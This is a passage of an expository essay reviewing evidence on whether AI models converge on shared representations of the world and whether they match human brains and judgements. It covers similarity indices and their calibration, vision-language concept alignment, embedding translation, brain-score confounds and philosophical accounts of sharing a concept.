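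"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for the trend towards similar representations. One is the contravariance principle, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks. Another is that a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. The third is that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

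These explanations concern agreement among models. To connect that agreement to the world, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and compared this with how language models trained on text arrange them. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours. This is direct evidence, though only for colour, that images and text can contain the same structure.

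### Why unrelated models can score highly

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity indices give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated.

One cause is width. Take two unrelated layers with d_x and d_y units, and suppose that every unit has mean 0 and variance 1 and varies independently of the others. Over a finite set of n inputs, each unit in one layer will still covary slightly with each unit in the other by luck. The expected square of this chance covariance is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x · d_y pairs of units, so the expected total, which Gröger and colleagues call the null interaction energy, is

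E‖C‖² = d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of covariances between the two layers. The top line of the CKA formula is this total multiplied by a constant, so CKA does not fall to zero for unrelated layers. If both layers have d units, its chance level is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that gives:

| Units in each layer | Linear CKA for unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
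| 4,096 | 0.80 |

Units in real layers are correlated, which lowers these figures, but wider layers still tend to score higher by chance.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while models with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920. More comparisons mean a higher maximum, even if every match is accidental. For M comparisons of unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues derive the bound

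expected maximum ≤ μ + c · σ · √(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and c is a constant. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects usually add up.

Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of inputs. They keep the images in order and reassign the captions at random, which leaves each model's geometry intact but destroys any relation between the two. They then search all the layers again, using the same shuffle for each layer, and record the highest score. After a few hundred shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

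calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

The same raw score can reflect very different amounts of agreement, depending on the threshold. A raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.067 with a threshold of 0.25, but would become 0.25 / 0.95 = 0.26 for a smaller pair of models with a threshold of 0.05.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem. If one model's ten neighbours for an image were a random draw from the other 1,023 images, each would have a chance of 10/1,023 of being among the other model's ten. The expected score for a single pair of layers is therefore

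k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,023 ≈ 0.01

regardless of the layers' width. The top score of 0.16 in the original study is far above this.

Gröger and colleagues repeated that study with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each index, they measured how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability:

| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
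| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to short distances, and found no agreement after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero, so the results weaken the case for convergence in the whole geometry but don't refute it.

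### Shared relations, distances and directions

Junwon You and colleagues object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local index that depends only on which items are related, while CKA is a global index that depends on the numerical strength of the relations. Either change could explain the difference in results.

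To separate them, You and colleagues used a global index that ignores distances. They computed each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees share. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the models. It also correlated at 0.968 with the neighbour score. They conclude that models converge globally as well as locally in which items are related. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This makes the high correlation less surprising, and it means the tree is only a partial test of global structure.

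They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ )

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and τ here controls how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The average alignment fell as follows:

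| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter formula has to give lower scores, so the drop in scores alone proves little. More importantly, the tendency of larger models to match better also weakened as the comparison became stricter. This supports the view that models converge much more on which items are related than on the distances between them.

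Models may also share directions. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 vision and language models. They first whitened each model's space, rescaling it so that the data vary equally in every direction. They then rotated one space onto another and tested whether steps such as the one from "cat" to "dog" point the same way in both. The average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. However, whitening removes the kind of stretching that made networks A and C look different in the opening example. The models therefore share directions once such differences are removed, but their distances may still differ.

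### Agreement about categories and about details

A weakness of the neighbour score is that its meaning depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures with captions. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour might reasonably be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, so the two would not match.

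With ten neighbours, the score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so size alone does not explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection (150,000 neighbours out of 15 million), the score between vision and language stayed stable. They argue that the original test was just as coarse, since ten out of 1,024 is about 1 percent. They interpret the "local" agreement that survives calibration as agreement about broad categories.

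Short captions might explain the low agreement between vision and language models, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this on photographs in 1,000 classes, with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, RSA scores between vision and language models were only 51 to 58 percent of those between two good vision models.

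Researchers disagree about whether language models still become more similar to vision models as they get stronger. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow this trend when ability is measured by reasoning tests, though they partly follow it on tests closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer language models if the captions are informative enough. The captions may explain the disagreement, because Koepke and colleagues used the original short Wikipedia captions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and the data it processes, so the models alone are unlikely to explain a similarity score. Both studies of the trend report that a vision model and a language model are still much less alike than two models of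 the same kind.

### Do vision and language models share concepts?

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) tested individual concepts in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, whereas a neighbour score averages over a whole collection. They averaged a vision model's activation vectors for many pictures of a concept to represent it visually, and averaged a language model's vectors for a word in Wikipedia sentences to represent the word. Using 70 percent of the concepts, they found the rotation that best aligned the visual vectors with the matching word vectors. They then applied the rotation to the remaining concepts and looked for the correct word among 79,059 candidates.

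For the best pair of models, the correct word was among the nearest 100 for 64.1 percent of the visual concepts, compared with about 0.15 percent by chance. Larger language models did better, and a rotation learned from nouns alone also worked to some extent for verbs and adjectives. The best vision model learned from labelled pictures, so its categories partly came from language, but one that learned without labels reached about 55 percent.

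The success rate depended on the word:

| Type of word | Correct word among the nearest 100 |
|---|---|
| One meaning | 57.2% |
| Four or more meanings | 25.4% |
| Rare (beyond the 100,000 most frequent) | 64.0% |
| Common (among the 10,000 most frequent) | 24.7% |

Words with several meanings are harder to match to pictures because averaging a word's vectors over sentences blends its meanings. The vector for "bank" would lie somewhere between rivers and money, away from pictures of either. The effect of frequency may be partly due to the same blending, since common words tend to have more meanings.

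Li and colleagues describe the nearest 100 words as roughly a coarse semantic class. The best pair of models ranked the correct word first for only about one concept in twenty. Some of the nearest words were unrelated in meaning. For pictures of a royal palm, they included "palm tree", but also "palazzo" and "paladins", apparently because of their spelling. The result is good evidence that the two kinds of model arrange broad classes similarly, but weaker evidence that they share a concept as specific as ROYAL PALM. It does not test whether the states play similar roles in the two models.

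Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist however large models become. For example, a caption that calls a picture "green" does not specify the shade, and no later processing can recover it from the caption. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the cosine similarity was 0.97 between the captions but −0.06 between the pictures. For two city scenes, it was 0.44 between the captions and 0.96 between the pictures.

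They also compared analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. Text models placed the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75 percent of the time, while vision models did so less than 45 percent of the time. This matters because, by a theorem in linear algebra, an exact linear map from one set of concept vectors to another exists only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. If zebra = horse + stripes in the first set, the same equation must hold in the second.

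Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map between vision and language preserves all concepts. Their evidence supports this for maps from language to vision, because the analogies are missing on the vision side. A map from vision to language could still exist, since it can discard visual details that words leave out. Li and colleagues tested this direction, and typical vision-language models use it. Real analogies also hold only approximately, so the theorem does not rule out a good approximate map in either direction.

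A further experiment tests the mismatch without relying on the theorem. Gideoni and colleagues trained a connection between a vision model and a language model on paired pictures and text, leaving out a few concepts, such as pizza. Each model had already learned the missing concepts separately, but the combined model named them in only 21.5 percent of test pictures, compared with 87.3 percent when the training included them. It described one pizza as a large round pie with a crust. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose rotation also found the right region far more often than the right word.

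### Translation without paired examples

Li and colleagues needed labelled pairs to find their rotation. Goldstone and Rogosky's program had matched concepts without any, but only between almost identical systems. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went much further with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector.

Their method, called vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, made from different passages, so it never sees both models' vectors for the same text. It trains a network that converts vectors from either model into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Training enforces several conditions:

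- a second network, which learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so;
- translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original;
- the dot products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors in the other space (800 for tweets) belonged to the same passage. The ranges below cover pairs of models built on different base networks:

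| Test | Passages matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Texts like those used in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Between text models and CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–72% |

Without translation, matching these vectors was no better than guessing. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later applied linear transformations to the same task.

These results resolve a doubt left by the earlier simulations by showing that two separately trained models can differ substantially and still have internal patterns distinctive enough to determine which vectors correspond. But the method needs many vectors. When Jha and colleagues supplied only 10,000 from one of the models, accuracy fell to 1 percent in the pair they tested, compared with 81 percent when they supplied 50,000. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs. They conjecture that such translation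 is possible for models with the same objective and type of data, which is a much narrower claim than the Platonic hypothesis.

The evidence is weaker for images and words. Every method that Li and colleagues tried without image-word pairs failed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes later work by Schnaus and colleagues that succeeded on a small scale. Their method matched ten classes of pictures to their names with up to 100 percent accuracy. An image classifier built without any labelled pairs was right 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. However, ten classes allow far fewer wrong matches than a whole vocabulary would.

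Translation by structure alone still does not determine what the vectors are about, for the reason Newman gave. Jha and colleagues could extract information from as many as 80 percent of a set of private emails using only the emails' vectors, but only because they translated those vectors into the space of a model they could run. They could link that model's vectors to content by feeding it any text and seeing which vector came out, and the shared geometry let them extend this link to the unknown model's vectors.

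### Shared data, shared objectives or a shared world

Models might converge because they learn from the same data, have similar training objectives, or learn from data that describe the same world. Only the last explanation would fully support the Platonic hypothesis.

Li and colleagues argue that the structure shared by vision models and language models comes from the world. The models learn from separate data, they reason, so "the only common source of bias is the world". But people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. Koepke and colleagues would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories. Ramidi and Scharp add that the common structure could come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions particular to Earth.

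Some experiments do separate these explanations, by keeping one factor fixed and changing another:

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | architecture | whether the networks had been trained | directions agreed only after training |
| *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* | body of training data | objective | one objective needed 42 times fewer samples for the same alignment |
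| Jha and colleagues | type of data | training data and architecture | translation mostly succeeded on familiar kinds of text |

In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, untrained networks scored near zero, which is evidence that architecture alone does not explain the similarity. The training objective also affected different indices differently. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) reduced the agreement in directions but preserved the similarity of individual vectors. Training one model to copy another's pattern of similarities had the opposite effect.

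*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives the clearest evidence about training objectives. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view of it. On the same body of data, a JEPA with well-chosen views needed 21.6 million samples to reach a level of alignment that next-word prediction reached with 900 million. The paper also proves that two such models will have the same representations up to a rotation, provided both that their data depict the same world and that their training pairs link the same states of that world.

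Good performance is not enough to make networks match either. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified type of network that can converge perfectly, and shows that most of its best solutions do not match one another. Something about training must therefore select matching solutions, much as weight noise selected a single geometry in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

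None of these experiments shows whether models match because of the world itself or because of how people record it. Testing this would require data that people did not select, such as recordings from cameras and microphones placed at random. If models trained on such recordings matched each other as well as current models do, people's choices about what to photograph and describe could not explain the match.

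## Comparisons between AI models and human brains or judgements

A match between an AI model and a person would be more surprising than a match between two models, because brains are made of different material and learn differently. Shared data could still explain part of the match, since models learn from photographs and sentences that people made. Researchers look for such matches by comparing models with recordings of brain activity and with people's judgements about which things are alike.

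### Scoring a model against a brain

Many of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers show a person hundreds of photographs or sentences and give the same items to the model. For each voxel, they fit a linear mapping from the model's units to that voxel's responses to some of the items, then test its predictions on the rest. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) compute the "brain score" as the share of variation in the remaining responses that the mapping explains.

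Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers therefore often divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the noise allows. RSA, the main alternative, needs no fitted weights.

Many AI models predict brain responses well through a linear mapping. According to *Contravariance Theory*, models that perform better on AI tasks generally predict these responses better, in vision, hearing and language. Early layers also tend to match the brain areas that process a stimulus first, and late layers the areas that process it last. Layer size alone would not explain this order. Yamins and Nayebi attribute it to contravariance, the idea that hard tasks leave few solutions.

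### Odd-one-out judgements

Judgements offer a way to study human representations without a scanner. In the most common task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The usual collection, THINGS, has 1,854 objects, which make about 1.06 billion possible trios. Researchers have gathered 4.7 million answers from more than 12,000 people and fitted a model that gives each object a weight of zero or more on several dozen dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the dot product of their weights, and for objects i, j and k,

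P(k is the odd one out) = e^s(i,j) / ( e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k) )

If dog and wolf have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 1 to car, the model predicts that people will pick the car 79 percent of the time.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same trios to ChatGPT-3.5, as names and descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, as photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number found for people. Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and models shared dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, but several human dimensions for colour and shape, such as red and tubular, had no counterpart in the models.

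*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a larger comparison of word meanings. It compared models' ratings of about 4,442 concepts with people's. The models matched people well on features such as emotion, but less well on those involving the senses and movement. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with additional training on images.

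These studies compare answers, but a model's answers may not reflect the geometry of any particular layer. Du and colleagues checked this with 48 objects and two models whose activation vectors they could read. Similarities based on answers correlated with similarities based on activation vectors at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched people much better than its vectors did (0.70 against 0.42), but those vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, and later parts produce the answers. Agreement in judgements is therefore weak evidence about one chosen layer, though another layer might match better.

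In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues worked from activation vectors instead. For each trio of images, they counted the two with the largest dot product in the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, as the similar pair. The resulting similarities correlated with people's at 0.55. But most human dimensions concerned what an object is or is for, while the network relied more on how it looks. Even dimensions that seemed to correspond differed in detail. For example, the network's animal dimension was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. In many trios, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions.

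### Different indices give different verdicts

Du and colleagues also used their dimensions to predict fMRI responses to photographs of natural scenes. As a yardstick, they used the dimensions derived from people's own judgements. How close the models came depended on the method:

| Share of the yardstick's performance | RSA | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | about 60% | about 90% |
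| Gemini Pro Vision | about 85% | nearly 100% |

The text-only model is far from people by RSA but close by linear prediction. Linear prediction, unlike RSA, can enlarge a dimension that the model barely uses. Similarity measures disagree about other models too. *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (Soni et al., 2024) found that the choice of measure changed both the ranking of models and which layers appeared to correspond to which brain areas.

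Flexible fitting can also favour the wrong model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* used each of 20 vision models to generate a set of odd-one-out answers, then fitted all 20 to each set. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the answers. When the answers come from people, nobody knows the right model in advance, so such an error would go unnoticed.

### Training a network on human similarities

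Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the training data and objective of early vision models had a large effect on how well they matched human similarity judgements, while size and architecture had almost none. This contrasts with the Platonic hypothesis, under which larger models should converge.

Another approach is to train models directly to match human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, adjusted one vision model to reproduce the THINGS judgements. They used it to generate a large set of artificial judgements about other photographs, and trained several more models on these. They then collected new human judgements on three kinds of trio: some mixed very different categories, some came from a single category, and some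 tested the boundary between categories.

| Type of trio | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Single category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains came in comparisons between broad categories. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after this training it placed lizards near other animals. The models also became more like one another, and their uncertainty corresponded better to how long people took to answer.

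The models appear to exceed human agreement in two rows because the table scores them against the majority answer. Suppose 70 percent of people give one answer and 30 percent give another. Two people picked at random agree 58 percent of the time, while a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with 70 percent of people. A score above the human figure therefore means the model is close to the average person.

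Since these models learned to imitate human judgements, their agreement with new judgements of the same kind does not show that they acquired human concepts. Their improvement on other tasks is more informative, because it shows that the human arrangement is useful for more than predicting similarity judgements. Their accuracy at classifying pictures after seeing one example of each class rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also made fewer errors on photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers.

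### Matching colours without labels

Researchers using RSA assume that red in one system corresponds to red in the other. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the correspondence could be recovered from the distances between colours alone, as Goldstone and Rogosky had tried with simulated systems. Kawakita and colleagues averaged similarity ratings for pairs of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red–green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from computer colour codes, such as #FF0000 for red.

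The method looks for a table Γ, where Γ(i,k) is the strength of the match between colour i in one system and colour k in the other. It minimises

Σ ( D(i,j) − D′(k,l) )² · Γ(i,k) · Γ(j,l)

where D and D′ are the distances in the two systems and the sum covers all i, j, k and l. The sum is small if pairs of colours are about as far apart as the pairs they match. Kawakita and colleagues used the colour labels only afterwards, to count how many colours had found their counterparts. They also included RGB and LAB, two standard formulas for the distance between colours.

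| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random guessing would match 1.1 percent of colours. LAB has a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that matching reveals fine structure that correlation misses, and that GPT-4's answers do not simply reproduce either formula. But matching counts near misses as complete failures, and GPT-3.5 often paired a colour with a close neighbour. The best fit for a nearly symmetrical arrangement could also be the wrong way round, which would lower the matching rate.

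GPT-4's high rate is strong evidence that its answers contain the detailed structure of human colour judgements. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to its activation vectors, so the result concerns what GPT-4 can report about colour, and its internal geometry might differ. They also note that the models and participants shared an English-language background, which may have made the match closer.

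### When the stimuli create the match

Two systems can also match because different features vary together in the researchers' photographs. Suppose one network has a single unit that responds to how animal-like an object's shape is, and another has a single unit that responds to how green the background is. In ordinary photographs, animals often stand on grass and vehicles on roads, so the two units would often respond similarly.

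| | Shape unit | Green unit, usual backgrounds | Green unit, backgrounds rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 9 | 8 (lawn) | 8 (lawn) |
| horse | 8 | 9 (meadow) | 1 (street) |
| car | 1 | 2 (road) | 9 (meadow) |
| van | 2 | 1 (street) | 2 (road) |

One of the two networks never represented backgrounds, and the other never represented shapes. With the usual backgrounds, they still have a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 0.92, and a linear mapping from one to the other explains 92 percent of the variation. When the same objects and backgrounds appear in new combinations, the RSA score falls to −0.48 and the linear mapping explains 2 percent.

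Testing on new photographs would not expose the problem if the new animals also stand on grass. Calibrating against shuffled inputs would not expose it either, because the two features do occur together in these photographs. *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović et al., 2022) calls this a mimic effect. It demonstrates the effect in comparisons involving computer models and the brains of monkeys and people, and finds that similarity scores could change when the test stimuli changed. The remedy is to choose stimuli that separate the features, which requires a hypothesis about what each system might be encoding.

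### What language models predict in the brain

Confounds have affected prominent results on language. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. In one set, the best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the variation that could be explained given the noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also work by predicting the next word. Even untrained models scored well, which suggested that their architecture was already somewhat brain-like.

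Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings and found that one source of error was how earlier studies had divided the data. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The earlier studies had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage landed in both. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about the language. It predicted the main set of recordings better than GPT2-XL did. Keeping each passage within a single set nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with a correlation of −0.93 between the old and new scores in one experiment.

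With the data properly divided, the length of a sentence and its place in the passage accounted for at least 98 percent of what the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added further features step by step:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's predictions explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus word vectors that ignore context | 81% | 90% |
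| Plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

GPT2-XL's brain score was only between 0.03 and 0.04 before any correction for noise. The model did no better than guessing the average on brain recordings of people listening to stories.

The datasets behind these findings were small, and Feghhi and colleagues say that complex features might matter more in recordings with many hours of data from each person. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to more models and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* and found similar confounds, but they add that many studies avoid these confounds. *Open reviews* (2025), which discusses their work, likewise traces the error in dividing the data to a particular thread of papers. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with the brain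 persist under new similarity measures and are specific to models trained on human language.

The remaining match is better evidence that models and brains carry some of the same information about words than that they share a mechanism. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, but neither the models' prediction errors nor the compression of their representations explained which layers scored best. This weakens the case for a shared mechanism more than the case for shared information. In the table above, word vectors, which record a good deal about what words mean, raised the share explained by 42 percentage points in one experiment and 29 in the other. Shared information about word meanings is closer to what a theory of concepts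 requires than shared information about sentence length would be.

### Images that only the model recognises

A similarity score covers only the inputs researchers choose, so they can also search for inputs to which a model and a person respond differently. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. The researchers made each one by starting from noise and adjusting it until the activations matched.

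Metamers from the late layers of vision and hearing models were often completely unrecognisable to people. An image could look like coloured static and still produce almost the same late-layer activations as a photograph of a dog. Changing the models made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the models did. Other models often failed to recognise them too, so each model ignored some differences that people and other models detect. Scores on standard brain benchmarks did not reliably indicate how recognisable a model's metamers would be.

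Theories of content differ on how much this matters. On a simple causal theory, a state that both dogs and static reliably cause is not about dogs alone. On a teleosemantic theory, the model's response to static could be an error, since nothing like the static played a part in its training. On either theory, metamers show that a model's dog state has causes that a person's lacks, and comparing distances among ordinary photographs cannot reveal this difference.

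### How much people differ

Models need not match people more closely than people match each other, so researchers need to know how much people vary. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager) used fMRI to compare 414 people. In higher areas of the cortex, the location of activity differed considerably from person to person, but the distances among activity patterns were similar. A comparison of twins suggested that this geometry is less heritable than the location of activity and more sensitive to the environment a person grows up in.

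People's judgements about particular concepts vary more than one might expect. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people about ten animals and ten American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88 percent of the time.

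Allowing for this inconsistency, Marti and colleagues then estimated that there were between 5 and 13 distinct patterns of answers for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two people had the same pattern was between 14 and 70 percent for an animal and between 13 and 33 percent for a politician. People usually expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

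The study also reports average agreement between people of 50 percent, and as low as 33 percent for some concepts. These figures can't simply be how often two people gave the same answer. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. The estimated patterns are therefore better evidence, but people gave their repeated answers in a single session. If they would be less consistent from one week to the next, some of the patterns may reflect temporary differences.

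Marti and colleagues treat each pattern as a variant of the concept. A second experiment shows some of the differences. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Two people who disagree about gracefulness could just have different opinions about the same animal, which is the problem of collateral information again.

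*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same label-free method as Kawakita and colleagues to compare how one group of people judged materials by eye with how they described them in words. The two arrangements matched on broad categories but not on individual items. A language model that matches people only on broad categories may therefore be about as close to human vision as people's own descriptions are.

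### Falling within human variation

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose judging models against the variation between individual humans or animals. Researchers choose an index and compute two sets of distances, one between the model and each individual and one between pairs of individuals. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must pass on both behaviour and internal representations.

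On common tests of object vision in monkeys and people, the best models reach about 90 percent of the similarity between individuals. The gap is much larger for part of the monkey frontal cortex, and models also fall short on brain recordings of people listening to sounds. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers need harder tests more than slightly better scores on the old ones.

The statistical part of the test is easy to pass with little data. Many monkey studies use two animals, which gives at most two comparisons between animals and two between the model and an animal. Even if both model-animal distances were larger than both animal-animal distances, a rank-based test could not give a p-value below 1/6, so it could never find a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Only the other condition, that the model's distances must not be systematically larger, could then make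 a model fail.

A model could also differ from people by a normal amount but in an abnormal way. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each of ten questions about seals and all agree that seals have no feathers. Two randomly chosen people would disagree on 4.2 questions on average. A model that gives the majority answer to the ten contested questions but says that seals have feathers would disagree with a randomly chosen person on 4.0 on average. The model is therefore closer to people than they are to each other, even though no person shares its mistake.

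Feather and colleagues let researchers choose the index, and each choice defines a different test. Researchers could therefore design an index that gives more weight to the questions on which people agree. They need to choose the stimuli just as carefully, since a network that detects green backgrounds might fall within human variation on photographs of animals in fields.

### What sharing a concept can require

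People with different similarity judgements can point out the same penguins, correct each other's mistakes and learn from the same book. But if sharing a concept required identical geometry, few people would share even the concept of a penguin. Block's proposal to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity fits this variation between people, as does Shea's view that the distances between clusters are not part of their content.

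The colour study shows why a close match cannot be a general requirement for sharing a concept. GPT-4 matched 91.4 percent of the colours of people with typical vision, while people with red–green colour blindness matched 7.5 percent. Yet a colour-blind person knows that ripe tomatoes are red, can ask for the red folder, and accepts correction about which folder it is. A test based on matching would imply that GPT-4, but not a colour-blind person, shares most people's concept of red.

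*Avoiding Conflict* discusses the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, which is roughly the ability to connect a word with other words, and referential competence, which is the ability to apply it to things. Brain damage can impair one and spare the other. Colour-blind people have inferential competence with "red" but only part of the referential competence. GPT-4's ratings came from colour codes in text, so they provide little evidence of whether it could pick out a red folder.

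People can share a concept even if they apply it badly, because they rely on others who apply it well. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still ask a gardener which of the two is in the garden, and the question is about two kinds of tree even if they picture both the same way. Whether a language model's words can depend on human experts in the same way is part of the dispute over what determines content.

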